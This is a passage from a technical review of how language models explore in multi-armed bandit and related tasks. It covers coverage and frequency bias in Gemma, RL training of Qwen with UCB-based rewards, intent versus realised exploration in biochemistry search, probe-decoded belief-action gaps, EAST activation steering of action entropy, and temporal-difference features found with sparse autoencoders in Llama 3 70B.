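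Once the model has tried every arm, the greedy arm and the optimal arm are the same, and choosing it counts as optimal. A choice can therefore count as greedy only while some arm remains untried. UCB gives an untried arm an infinite score, because its bonus divides by the number of pulls, which is zero. So most of the gap comes from rounds in which UCB would have picked an untried arm and the model didn't. The reasoning in those rounds could be correct without any accurate arithmetic, as long as the model gave the untried arm an infinite score. This makes the 90% figure weaker evidence that the model can carry out UCB than it first appears.

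### Greediness and frequency bias

Schmied and colleagues use "greediness" to mean a strong preference for the best arm among the few the model has tried. This is worse than the greedy rule, which pulls every arm at least once. They measured it with action coverage, the share of arms the model has tried.

With ten arms and written reasoning, Gemma 2 2B tried 40% of the arms in 50 rounds, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. Coverage stopped rising after roughly ten rounds, even when the game was extended to 100. The arms' names also affected coverage. When the arms had numbers instead of colours, the 27B model tried almost 90% of them.

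Frequency bias is a tendency to repeat whichever arm appears most often in the history, even if its rewards are low. To test for it, Schmied and colleagues took short histories from random play, repeated the last pull up to 100 times and recorded the probability the model gave each arm. They counted a choice of the most frequent arm as "greedy" if that arm also had the highest reward, and as "frequent" if another arm was better. The 2B model made frequent choices 96% of the time and the 27B model 14% of the time.

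The 2B model's action entropy fell as the repetitions increased, while the 27B model's rose. The larger model still played greedily, so its rising entropy was not a sign of exploration.

### Rewarding the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. In each round, the model wrote up to 256 tokens of reasoning and named an arm. The training raised the probability of the whole text, including the reasoning, when higher rewards followed. A penalty of 5 discouraged answers that named no valid arm, and another term kept the model close to its original version. The models were tested on bandits they had not seen in training.

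Training lowered regret overall and raised the 2B model's coverage of ten arms by 12 percentage points. It also weakened frequency bias. The share of frequent choices fell from 70% to 35% in histories with at most ten repetitions but stayed high in histories with many. The gains depended on written reasoning, without which the trained 2B model barely matched an untrained one that reasoned.

Higher coverage alone doesn't show better exploration, since a player that chooses at random tries nearly all of ten arms within 50 rounds. Regret also fell, so purely random choice is an unlikely explanation. A bonus of 1 for each untried arm during training raised coverage further, from 50% to 70%, but the bonus rewards novelty whether or not the new information is useful.

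Forcing the model to try every arm at the start improved performance the most, with or without training. Schmied and colleagues conclude that these models choose well when they have enough information, and that their main failure is not collecting it. They also claim that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they didn't test this directly. They measured the gap only in the 27B model and reported results after training only for the smaller models.

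### Lower regret with more early failures

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, compared several ways of training Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompt summarised each arm's pulls and average reward, and the model reasoned before choosing. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce worked UCB calculations and the resulting choices. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own reasoning and received one of three rewards:

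- the payout from the arm, which includes all the luck of the draw
- a "strategic" reward based on the chosen arm's true mean, scaled from 0 for the worst arm to 1 for the best
- an "algorithmic" reward of 1 if the choice matched UCB's and 0 if it didn't

The strategic reward removes the effect of luck, because choosing a good arm earns the same credit even when that pull yields a poor result. Computing it requires the arms' true means, which are available to the trainer but not to the model. The algorithmic reward is the easiest to learn from because it immediately indicates whether each choice was right. The 3B model did not improve when trained with the strategic reward, but it could learn from UCB's choices.

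The training games lasted 50 rounds and the test games 300. In games of the kind used for training, every trained 7B model stayed competitive with UCB and Thompson sampling over all 300 rounds. Most also did well when the type of reward changed, for example from values drawn from a bell curve to just 0 or 1. But one model, which had learned worked calculations only on rewards of 0 and 1, often miscalculated the scores when rewards could be negative and then disregarded them.

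The next table shows results for 64 test games with five arms. Both the true means and the rewards followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows the number of games with a suffix failure from round 50 onwards.

| Player | Average reward | Choices of the leading arm | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.01 | 98% | 16 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 85% | 0 |
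| UCB | 1.04 | 95% | 2 |
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 0.79 | 65% | 0 |
| Supervised training | 1.05 | 96% | 4 |
| Payout reward | 1.01 | 92% | 1 |
| Strategic reward | 1.01 | 96% | 2 |
| Algorithmic reward | 1.05 | 97% | 5 |

The model trained with the algorithmic reward earned slightly more than UCB, its teacher, but abandoned the best arm (a suffix failure) in five games, compared with two for UCB. That difference could easily be chance. The untrained model had no suffix failures, which is stronger evidence of a difference, because if both models were equally likely to fail, all five failures would come from the trained model only about 3% of the time. However, the untrained model may have avoided these failures through noise, since it passed over the leading arm in a third of all rounds. A suffix failure can also reduce the reward very little in these games, because the second-best arm is sometimes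 almost as good as the best.

The algorithmic reward encourages greedy play even though it is meant to teach UCB. UCB took the leading arm in 83% of its first 50 rounds, so a student that always took the leading arm on those histories would earn 83% of the possible reward without computing an exploration bonus.

Chen and colleagues found a related shortcut in the written reasoning of the model trained with this reward. In 98% of cases, it used this formula:

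score = m(a) + C · √(ln(n(a) + 1) / n(a))

The model's formula has ln(n(a) + 1) where UCB has ln t, so the model's bonus for an arm stays fixed until the model pulls that arm again, while UCB's bonus grows with every step the arm isn't pulled.

Suppose that one of two arms gave −0.5 on its only pull, the other averages 0.5, and C is 0.5. UCB returns to the first arm after about 125 rounds. Under the model's formula, that arm's score stays at −0.08, so an agent following the formula never returns to it. The formula described the model's choices better than UCB did, but not perfectly, because the model also made arithmetic mistakes. When the model departed from the formula, it took the leading arm more than 86% of the time.

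### Why a greedier player can win on average

In the table, the greedy rule abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its games but still got a slightly higher average reward than Thompson sampling, which never abandoned it. A game with two arms shows how this can happen. One arm has an average reward of 1 and the other has 0, but individual rewards vary a lot.

The cautious player keeps checking both arms. It spends 20 of its 100 pulls on the worse arm in every game and earns about 80. The quick player tries each arm five times and then stays with the one that looks better. In nine games out of ten it picks the better arm and earns about 95, but when it picks the worse arm it earns only 5.

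| Player | Nine games in ten | One game in ten | Average over 100 pulls | Average over 1,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80 | 80 | 80 | 960 |
| Quick | 95 | 5 | 86 | 896 |

The quick player has the higher average over 100 pulls because it saves 15 pulls in most games, which outweighs a disastrous result in one game in ten. The median doesn't reflect these disasters. In a game of 1,000 pulls, the cautious player might need only 40 pulls to check the worse arm, because it checks less often as the evidence grows. But the quick player's mistake now wastes 995 pulls, so the cautious player has the higher average.

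Training that rewards average payout over short games should therefore favour the quick player. Whether this is a fault depends on the use. A few bad runs may not matter much for a website choosing headlines, but in a medical trial a bad run means giving most patients the worse treatment, and a good average over many trials does little to make up for that.

### Stated intent and realised exploration

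A model can also say it intends to explore and then choose options that reveal little. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models chose experiments in seven problems from biochemistry and materials science, and the results came from an existing dataset for each problem.

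One problem was to find the best conditions for a chemical reaction. The options were 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the catalyst), 4 bases, 4 solvents, 3 temperatures and 3 concentrations, which make 1,728 combinations. The model could test 50 of them in ten batches. This resembles a bandit with far more arms than pulls, except that each result also gives some information about similar combinations.

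The models invoked exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. With so little variation, a yes-or-no label couldn't predict much, so another language model rated each trace on a scale from 0 to 1 for how strongly it expressed an intent to explore. Akke and colleagues compared this rating with three measures of the chosen batch:

- novelty: the share of components that differ from the nearest combination already tested
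- rarity: how seldom the chosen components appear in the history
- coverage gain: how many components the model tried for the first time

After adjustment for the stage of the search, the rating did not correlate with novelty or rarity and correlated only weakly with coverage gain. For example, a model might try a new ligand but keep the base, solvent, temperature and concentration of its best result so far. The model has done what it said it would, but the novelty of that choice is only 0.2.

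Akke and colleagues also fitted a choice formula like the one Zhang and colleagues used, with one weight for a candidate's predicted result and another for its uncertainty. The uncertainty weight was strongly negative, so the models avoided candidates whose results were hard to predict. A sentence in the prompt telling them to consider the whole search space and reduce uncertainty slightly weakened this avoidance but did not significantly change novelty, rarity or coverage gain.

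The paper attributes the problem to a lack of competence and explicitly rejects a gap between intention and action as the cause. It argues that the models follow their plans but can't recognise which experiments would be informative. As evidence, it reports that 94% of the exploratory ideas in the traces mentioned at least one component that the model then used in that batch. This test is easy to pass, because a batch contains several combinations, each with several components.

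One case looks more like a knowing-doing gap. The best ligand for the reaction was CgMe-PPh, a little-known compound. GPT-5.4 often described it as a possible "high-value exploration target", but used the ligand in only 41% of the cycles where it named it. The figure was 24% for Qwen3.5 and 64% to 95% for the other three models.

The intent rating is also imprecise. Three judges agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.84, but the rating correlated at only 0.24 with a separate count of exploratory ideas in the same traces, so it could miss a modest relationship. It still contains some signal, because its correlations with all three measures became positive when the models could use a statistical tool that estimates uncertainty.

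### Beliefs decoded from activations

A model's written reasoning and its answers to direct questions show only what it puts into words. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compared a model's actions with beliefs decoded from its activations. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which had to move through a small grid drawn in text to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal.

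The model receives the whole map of the grid at every step, so it never has to explore to find out where things are. The task is therefore not a bandit, but the experiment offers a way to test whether an action fits what the model represents.

Probes predicted the model's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. From the model's own actions, Okcu and colleagues also inferred a value g for each situation, on the assumption that the model tends to move towards situations it prefers. They define the belief-action gap as follows:

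gap = highest expected g available from any action − expected g of the action taken

Both expectations use the decoded belief. Suppose a probe decodes a 70% probability that the model is on square 1 and a 30% probability that it is on square 2. Moving up is worth 1 from square 1 and 0 from square 2, so its expected value is 0.70. Moving left is worth 0.2 and 0.6 respectively, so its expected value is 0.32. If the model moves left, the gap is 0.38.

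Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's decoded beliefs and its actions was 0.467 when it had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. Yet the decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning. In situations held out from the probes' training, the probes identified the exact square 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after it. So the closer match between belief and action did not come from more precise decoded beliefs about the grid.

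The size of the fall is hard to interpret. Okcu and colleagues fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale. The inferred values predicted only 29% of held-out actions before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the model's preferences. The probes also read the end of the prompt for the first measurement and the end of the reasoning for the second, and the model may store less about its position at the later point.

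Three examples don't depend on these estimates. In each, the model correctly identified a direction as blocked by a wall when asked separately, but still chose to move that way.

In a bandit, g would have to include the value of what the player learns as well as expected reward. If it included only expected reward, UCB1 would have a gap of 0.20 when it chose arm B, which averaged 0.40, over arm A, which averaged 0.60, even though that choice is deliberate exploration.

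### What could cause the gap

The written reasoning may not determine the choice. The model may choose an arm in some other way and write the calculation because the prompt requires it. In the grid world, the preferred action usually stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so some of the later text may explain a choice the model had already made.

But the reasoning text clearly has some influence on the choice. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that went with the borrowed reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the action that fitted the actual grid. Adding a sentence that called the model's second-choice action correct changed its choice in every case where it had been less than 70% confident, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% confident. A neutral sentence changed the choice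 only 10% of the time.

These edits often contained an instruction about what to do, or something close to one, so they don't show that a model acts on scores it has calculated. But the edits and the large drop in coverage when Gemma played without reasoning both make it likely that the reasoning affects the model's choices.

Another explanation is that the model computes the right value, but a habit has more influence on its choice. In Gemma 2 27B, the habit is unlikely to be simple repetition, since that model had little frequency bias. A tendency to choose arms that have already given high rewards fits its behaviour better.

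Akke and colleagues have some evidence that seeing past results in the prompt keeps models from exploring when they intend to. When past results were available only through the statistical tool, the models chose more uncertain candidates, and their stated intent predicted exploration better. However, the tool could rank candidates by UCB or other rules, so some of the extra exploration may have come from its suggestions.

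How the reasoning is scored may also create part of the gap. Schmied and colleagues give an example in which the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It wrote scores of 1.17 for blue, 1.47 for green and infinity for the untried buttons, then wrote, "The button with the highest UCB value is green," and pressed green.

The scoring method counts this reasoning as correct because an untried button has the highest written score. But the model's choice agrees with its written conclusion, so the mismatch is within the reasoning, between the scores and the conclusion. A model that wrote infinity without treating it as larger than 1.47 would produce the same text.

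Schmied and colleagues got similar results when their prompts stated that infinite scores are strictly better and that the model should always prefer them. This makes it less likely that the model simply lacked the rule, but one printed example can't show how often the conclusion contradicts the scores. Grading the conclusion separately for all 3,200 decisions would measure that.

Two more experiments on the same example could help distinguish between the explanations. In both, the researcher stops the model after it writes the scores and asks it to choose a button before it can write a conclusion. The first swaps the scores of blue and green and leaves everything else unchanged. The second deletes the history and the working, leaving only the original scores.

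| Explanation | Choice after swapping blue and green | Choice with only the scores left |
|---|---|---|
| The written scores don't drive the choice | Green | No clear favourite |
| A habit outweighs the scores | Mostly green | An untried button |
| The model ignores infinite scores | Blue | Green |

More than one explanation may apply, so the experiments need many histories, with the buttons' names and order varied. They should also record the probability the model assigns to each button, as well as its final choice.

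Internal measurements could also test whether the model represents the untried button as the best choice when it writes the scores, and whether strengthening that representation changes which button it presses. The grid-world results suggest this will be difficult. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction did. Replacing all of the model's activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning redirected the choice in 21% of cases, far less often than changing a sentence of the text did.

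## Steering a model's uncertainty about its actions

Steering has worked better on bandits than it did in the grid world. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) presents a method, EAST, that finds a direction associated with high action entropy and adds it while the model writes its answer. This direction doesn't favour any particular arm. The model then spreads its choices more evenly and writes more about uncertainty. Rahn and colleagues conclude that language models explicitly represent uncertainty about their own decisions, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

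### Early commitment between equal arms

The main experiments use Mixtral-8x7B, an open model Mistral released in 2023. The model chooses between two buttons, each of which gives points drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The buttons average 100 and 100, 99 and 101, or 95 and 105 points. The prompt tells the model to explore until it is fully confident which button is better, but doesn't specify how long the game lasts.

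In each round, the model writes a short thought and then names a button. The software samples 25 such answers to the same prompt, discards any that name no valid button, and plays one of the rest at random. Rahn and colleagues treat each button's share of the valid answers as its action probability and compute the entropy from these probabilities. They use natural logarithms, so the maximum entropy for two buttons is ln 2, or about 0.69. They ran 65 games of up to 50 rounds for each pair of averages.

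In all three versions, including the one with two equal buttons, the entropy fell quickly and the model settled on one button after a few rounds. When the buttons averaged 99 and 101, it often settled on the worse one.

To help judge how premature this was, the next table gives the chance that the better button has the higher average after a player has pressed each button the same number of times.

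| Average payouts | 1 press each | 5 presses each | 25 presses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 and 101 | 56% | 62% | 76% |
| 95 and 105 | 76% | 94% | over 99.9% |

When the two buttons' average rewards are 99 and 101, even a player who divides all 50 rounds equally will see the worse button ahead about one time in four. Choosing the worse button is therefore not a sign of overconfidence in itself, but settling on a button after a few presses is, because the evidence at that point is barely better than a coin toss. Pressing the worse button in every round loses only 100 points out of an expected 5,050, and when the buttons are equal, no choice loses anything.

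In one printed game with equal buttons, the model pressed Button 2 twice, for an average of 92.7 points, and then kept pressing Button 1. When Button 1 gave 77.47 points, the model justified staying with it by writing that this was still higher than Button 2's average. It also wrote that it would keep an eye on Button 2, but did not press it again.

### Temperature and action entropy

The simplest way to make a language model's output more varied is to raise the sampling temperature. In the task with equal buttons, Rahn and colleagues raised it until the model stopped producing valid answers. Up to that point, the model still settled on one button in most games.

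Temperature acts on each token separately, while the choice of button depends on the whole answer. Suppose the thought ends by recommending Button 1, and the logit for "1" is then 10 higher than the logit for "2". At temperature 1, the model names Button 2 about once in 22,000 answers. At temperature 1.5, it does so about once in 800. The same temperature applies to every word of the thought. If each of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of being nonsense, about 63% of thoughts contain some nonsense. The text can therefore become incoherent before the choice of button begins to vary.

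This result doesn't hold for every model and prompt. *DORA Explorer* reports the following figures for Llama 3.1 8B over 20 games of 500 rounds, with two standard algorithms for comparison.

| Player | Suffix failures | Choices of the best arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 85% | 13% | 86.9 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |
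| Greedy | 47% | 52% | 48.5 |
| UCB | 1% | 82% | 17.6 |

Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had little effect, but at 1.5 the model stopped abandoning the best arm and outperformed the greedy rule. It also gave more invalid answers and still passed over the best arm in a third of rounds. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) found that higher temperatures made models rely more on uncertainty when choosing in a game about combining elements.

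One possible reason for these differences is how much a model writes before it chooses. Temperature affects the choice more directly when the arm's name is among the first tokens of the answer. When the model writes out long reasoning first, temperature can affect the choice mainly by changing that reasoning.

### Following the choice through a thought

Rahn and colleagues also studied when the choice becomes fixed within a single answer. They stopped the model after each token of its thought, let it finish the answer 20 times from that point, and counted how often it named Button 1. This gives a probability for Button 1 at every point in the thought.

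In round 4 of one game, the probability shifted as the model wrote its thought, and individual words moved it towards one button or the other. In round 17 of the same game, the probability stayed the same from the beginning of the thought to the end, because the history had already settled the choice.

Even if none of 20 completions names the other button, the model's true probability of choosing it could still be as high as 14%. Two rounds of one game are too few to show how often such one-sided results occur, although the general fall in entropy suggests that they are common late in a game.

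The experiment examines only thoughts that the model would write on its own. In round 17, nearly all of these probably favor the same button, so the experiment doesn't test what a different argument would do. Even if a thought has no effect on the choice in ordinary play, editing it might change the choice, as inserting sentences did in the grid world.

If the history determines the model's choice before it starts reasoning, the activations at the end of the prompt should contain some sign of that choice. EAST uses these activations.

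### How to compute the vector

To build the vector, Rahn and colleagues took 65 games with equal buttons, which gave them 3,250 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the activation z at one layer, at the last token before the model starts its answer, and the entropy h of the 25 sampled choices. The steering vector u is

u = (1/Z) · Σ h · (z − z̄)

The sum runs over all rounds of all games, z̄ is the average activation in the prompt's game, and Z is the sum of all the entropies. Subtracting z̄ is called centring. EAST weights each prompt in proportion to its entropy, so it doesn't need to divide the prompts into two contrasting groups.

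In a toy example of the calculation, the game has three rounds and each activation has two numbers. The first number is the round, and the second represents uncertainty about which button is better.

| Round | h | z | z − z̄ | h · (z − z̄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | (1, 5) | (−1, 2) | (−0.6, 1.2) |
| 2 | 0.3 | (2, 4) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.3) |
| 3 | 0 | (3, 0) | (1, −3) | (0, 0) |

The average activation z̄ is (2, 3). The last column adds up to (−0.6, 1.5), and dividing by the total entropy of 0.9 gives u = (−0.67, 1.67). Round 3 has zero weight, but it still affects u through the average.

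During a game, the researcher adds the vector at every token that the model generates:

z → z + β·u

where β sets the strength. With β = 2, which is the paper's usual setting, the activation in round 3 changes from (3, 0) to (1.67, 3.33). The second number is now close to its value in round 2, so the model should have more doubt.

Without centring, the toy vector would be (1.33, 4.67), which is u plus the average activation (2, 3). In a real model, the average is probably much larger than the differences between rounds, so the uncentred vector would mostly contain what all the prompts have in common. Rahn and colleagues report that centring was essential in preliminary experiments. They say this is because activations become specialised to each game's events as its history grows, and centring helps isolate what the games share.

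### What steering changed

Rahn and colleagues tested the vector on 100 prompts from random points in games with unequal buttons. As they increased the steering strength β, the action entropy rose substantially over a wide range before many answers became invalid. Changing the temperature had almost no effect on the same prompts. In full games, the steered model was much less likely to settle early on one button.

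The effect was strongest in the middle of the network, peaking at layer 16, and the other experiments use that layer. To check that the vector's direction matters, Rahn and colleagues shuffled its entries, which changes the direction but keeps the length and the set of values. The shuffled vector did not change the entropy.

Steering also changed the model's written thoughts. Words such as "variance", "volatile", "uncertainty", "comparing" and "trials" became relatively more common, while "reinforces", "superior" and "maximize" were more typical without steering. This comparison covers whole games, in which the steered model switched buttons more often and so saw different results. Some of the new vocabulary may therefore describe those results. But Rahn and colleagues also print two answers to the same prompt. The unsteered model wrote that the last result justified its confidence in Button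 2, while the steered model wrote that both buttons varied a lot and chose Button 1 to learn more.

Steering does not necessarily make the model's thoughts more accurate. In another printed game, the steered model wrote that Button 1 had not come close to Button 2's best result of 119.97, although its first press of Button 1 had given 127.07. The unsteered model made similar mistakes, so one example can't show that steering causes them. A model can still sound uncertain while misstating the evidence, as it did here.

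The vector also worked when the wording changed. Rahn and colleagues computed one vector from games with buttons and another from games with slot machines, and each raised the entropy in both kinds of game. They also repeated the main experiments on DBRX, an open model from Databricks. DBRX, too, committed early to one button when the buttons were equal, and its own EAST vector raised the entropy before it made many answers invalid.

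### Uncertainty or an early point in the game

The toy vector gives a reason for caution about what EAST measures. Its first number is negative, so steering in round 3 also changes the round number from 3 to 1.67. Suppose later layers ignore the second number and simply explore in early rounds, then stop exploring. Steering would still increase the entropy, because the model would act as if the game had just begun.

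This follows from the formula. Within each game, the differences z − z̄ add up to zero, so subtracting the game's average entropy h̄ from every h changes nothing:

Σ h · (z − z̄) = Σ (h − h̄) · (z − z̄)

The right-hand side is the number of rounds times the covariance of entropy and activation within the game. The steering vector is therefore proportional to the average of these covariances over all games of equal length. Anything in the activations that rises or falls with entropy becomes part of the vector.

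As entropy falls over the course of a game, many other things change too. The prompt gets longer, one button's name appears more often, and the model's earlier thoughts, which stay in the prompt, contain more statements of confidence. All of these could contribute to the vector. In the toy game, replacing the entropies with the number of rounds left (2, 1 and 0) would give exactly the same vector.

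The shuffled vector shows that a disturbance of the same size isn't enough to produce the effect, but it can't show whether the original EAST vector represents doubt, a short prompt or a lack of repetition. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which uses random vectors as a control in a different task, points out that in a space with 2,048 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one. A shuffled EAST vector should likewise contain almost nothing of the original direction, so it should have no effect under any of these explanations.

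Transfer between buttons and slot machines also doesn't show whether the steered signal represents uncertainty or the round number, because both games have early rounds, growing prompts and repeated choices. The steered thoughts are better evidence for uncertainty, since the model wrote about variability, which a signal for the round number would not obviously cause. But people also talk about comparing options and needing more trials at the start of a game, so a model that acts as if it were in round 2 might write the same things.

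Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- Build a second vector from the number of rounds left, and check whether it points the same way as the EAST vector and raises the entropy as much.
- Compare different games at the same round. In round 10, one game may have two close averages and an entropy of 0.5, while another has a clear leader and an entropy of 0.1. Subtracting the average entropy and activation for round 10 removes everything that all games share at that point.
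- Write histories of equal length by hand, with equal numbers of presses and without the model's earlier thoughts, and vary only how close the two averages are.

If a vector from the last two experiments still raises the entropy, the case that the model represents uncertainty becomes much stronger. A vector that depends on the round could still be useful, because it often makes sense to explore early and stop later, as epsilon-greedy does with a shrinking ε. But such a vector would control the schedule of exploration rather than the model's response to evidence.

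*Steering the Language Axis* uses a test that would help show whether the model depends on the direction when it isn't being steered. The test removes the part of the activation that lies along the chosen direction and leaves the rest unchanged. If Mixtral needs the EAST direction to explore, removing it in the first few rounds should make the model commit even sooner. Rahn and colleagues don't report a test like this.

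### More entropy without better exploration

A vector that merely evens out the choice probabilities can work against directed exploration.

Suppose Button 1 has an average of 105 after 3 presses and Button 2 has an average of 99 after 15. UCB1 chooses Button 1 because its average is both higher and less certain. If the steering vector moves the model towards an even split, the model chooses Button 2 more often, even though Button 2 looks worse and the model has less to learn about it. When the less-tried button has the lower average, the same push looks like a search for information because the model chooses that button more often.

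Distinguishing the two would have required testing the vector on histories with the same averages but different numbers of presses. Rahn and colleagues report the entropy and the choices over time, but not regret or total reward, so it is unknown whether the steered model played better. They couldn't have tested this with the games that produced the vector, because the buttons in those games were equal and every player therefore had zero regret.

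A calculation for the buttons that average 95 and 105 points shows why either result was possible. The game lasts 50 rounds, and each press of the worse button earns 10 fewer points on average than a press of the better one.

| Player | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| Presses each button once, then stays with the higher result | 125 |
| Presses each button five times, then stays with the higher average | 73 |
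| Chooses the worse button in 30% of rounds throughout | 150 |

The third player has an entropy of 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69, and never gets stuck. It still loses more than a player that commits after one press of each button, because it keeps pressing the worse button after the evidence is clear. The second player does best because it explores only at the start.

EAST adds the same vector at the same strength in every round, so it has no built-in way of stopping. The model's entropy may still fall as evidence accumulates, perhaps enough for good play despite the steering, but only measuring regret would show this. In the first version of the paper, Rahn and colleagues acknowledged that EAST doesn't determine how much an agent should explore or how exploration should change over time. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), many studies have found that steering is very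 sensitive to strength and that using one strength for all inputs often gives poor results.

### Later work on steering exploration

The DBRX experiment comes from the original paper, and no one seems to have independently replicated it on bandits. Another steering attempt, on Llama 3 8B, failed. *DORA Explorer* cites EAST as an earlier way to control exploration but doesn't include it in its bandit comparison, which does measure regret. Its method prompts the model for several candidate actions and then samples among them, with more randomness early in the game. With Llama 3.1 8B, regret was 28.7, compared with 34.6 for the best fixed temperature, so an external schedule modestly reduced regret without changing the activations.

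The closest successor, *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026), uses a different task. The researchers asked five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to list as many animals as they could. The models tended to name several animals of one kind, such as sea animals, before moving to another. The paper treats staying within a category as exploitation and switching as exploration. Leckie and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a switch from the activations just before it, and turned the classifier's weights into a steering vector.

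Gemma 2 9B switched categories 29% of the time on average. Adding the steering vector at layer 26 raised this to 70%, and subtracting it lowered it to 7%. Leckie and colleagues compared these effects with those of a random vector of the same length, with any component along the steering direction removed. The results varied between models and layers, and steering towards fewer switches was less reliable than steering towards more.

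Testing both signs improves on EAST because it shows that the direction can reduce the behaviour as well as increase it. Timing is also less of a problem, because a model switches many times in one list, whereas Mixtral's entropy mostly falls once per game. But the activations moved further along the switching direction with each animal from the same category, so the vector may still partly represent how long the model has stayed in that category. Because the animals have no rewards, more switching can't show that a model seeks information about uncertain options.

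An obvious extension of EAST would be to steer only when the model is overconfident. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied when to intervene in an agent's run, using written messages instead of vectors. They took 1,864 recorded runs on tasks such as operating simulated apps and shopping online, tried four kinds of advice at every step before the last, and let the agent finish each time. On the app tasks, measures of the model's uncertainty were moderately good at identifying runs that would fail, but poor at identifying the step where advice would help. For one kind of advice, even the best measure had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit. Advice at a random step also lowered the average score of runs that would otherwise have succeeded. A version of EAST triggered by low entropy could have the same problem, since a model's entropy is also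 low when it has good reason to be confident.

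## Reward-learning signals inside Llama 3 70B

The EAST vector concerns how widely a model spreads its choices. To play bandits well, a model also has to learn from each reward, so some part of its activations should track whether a result was better or worse than expected. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They found a feature that resembles the temporal-difference (TD) error, which many algorithms use to learn from rewards, and Llama played worse without it. This is good evidence that Llama uses the feature, but weaker evidence that the feature is a TD error.

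### Q-values and the TD error

The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and chooses well afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount γ between 0 and 1. The agent starts with rough estimates of these values and corrects them as it plays. After each action it computes the TD error:

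δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new situation, and the maximum is the value of the best action there. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ

The learning rate α sets the step size. This algorithm is Q-learning. SARSA, which Liang and Lai's transformers computed, uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one.

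In a bandit there is only one situation, and a pull doesn't change what the agent can earn later. The middle term drops out, which leaves the reward minus the expected reward:

δ = r − Q(a)

For example, if an arm has a value of 0.5 and gives a reward of 1, the error is 0.5. With a learning rate α of 0.2, the new value is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the arm gives 0 instead, the error is −0.5 and the value falls to 0.4. If α is 1/n(a), where n(a) counts the arm's pulls including the latest, the value equals the average reward that greedy and UCB1 use. A constant α gives more weight to recent rewards.

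The middle term matters when an action leads to reward only later. Suppose going left earns nothing but leads to a place where another action earns 9 points. All values start at 0, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99. The first time the agent collects the 9 points, the value of that second action rises to 0.9. The next time it goes left, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 0.9 − 0 ≈ 0.89, whereas a signal for reward alone would be zero because the move earns no points.

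### A game with two steps

Demircan and colleagues gave Llama a game of this sort as text. The first choice, left or right, leads to an apple or an orange and always earns 0 points. The second choice, again left or right, earns points and ends the episode. Llama played 100 separate runs of 30 episodes each. A program chose at random in the first 7 episodes of each run, and after that Llama's choices were sampled at temperature 1.

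Unlike a bandit, this game requires the player to credit the first choice with points that arrive after the second. It is easier than most bandits in another respect, because the rewards and routes involve no chance and a single visit shows how many points a route gives. There are only four routes. If one of them is best, seven random episodes include it in 87% of runs, and they include all four routes in 51%. Llama therefore had little exploring left to do and mainly had to use the results already in its history.

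Llama earned significantly more than chance and often found the best route. The smaller Llama 3 8B stayed at roughly chance level.

Demircan and colleagues fitted three models to Llama's choices to describe how it played. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the sum of −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the action Llama took. A lower score means a better fit.

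| Model of Llama's choices | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2,729 |
| Short-sighted Q-learning (γ = 0) | 2,864 |
| Repeating earlier choices | 5,745 |

The short-sighted model learns only from immediate reward. The first choice always earns 0, so the model can't learn to prefer either side at that step, and its disadvantage must come mainly from those first choices. The difference between the two models is reliable (paired test across the 100 runs, p = 0.001).

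The difference is also small. Llama made 4,600 choices after the random episodes. If the scores cover those choices, guessing would score 3,188, and Q-learning typically gave Llama's actual choice a probability of about 55%, compared with 54% for the short-sighted model. Sampling at temperature 1 makes some choices unpredictable for any model, but these figures don't rule out other descriptions of how Llama played.

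The poor score for repetition counts against a rigid habit of repeating, but not against a mild one. The score is worse than chance, which couldn't happen if the fit could reduce the strength of repetition to zero. Demircan and colleagues themselves suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model.

### Matching features to the learning model

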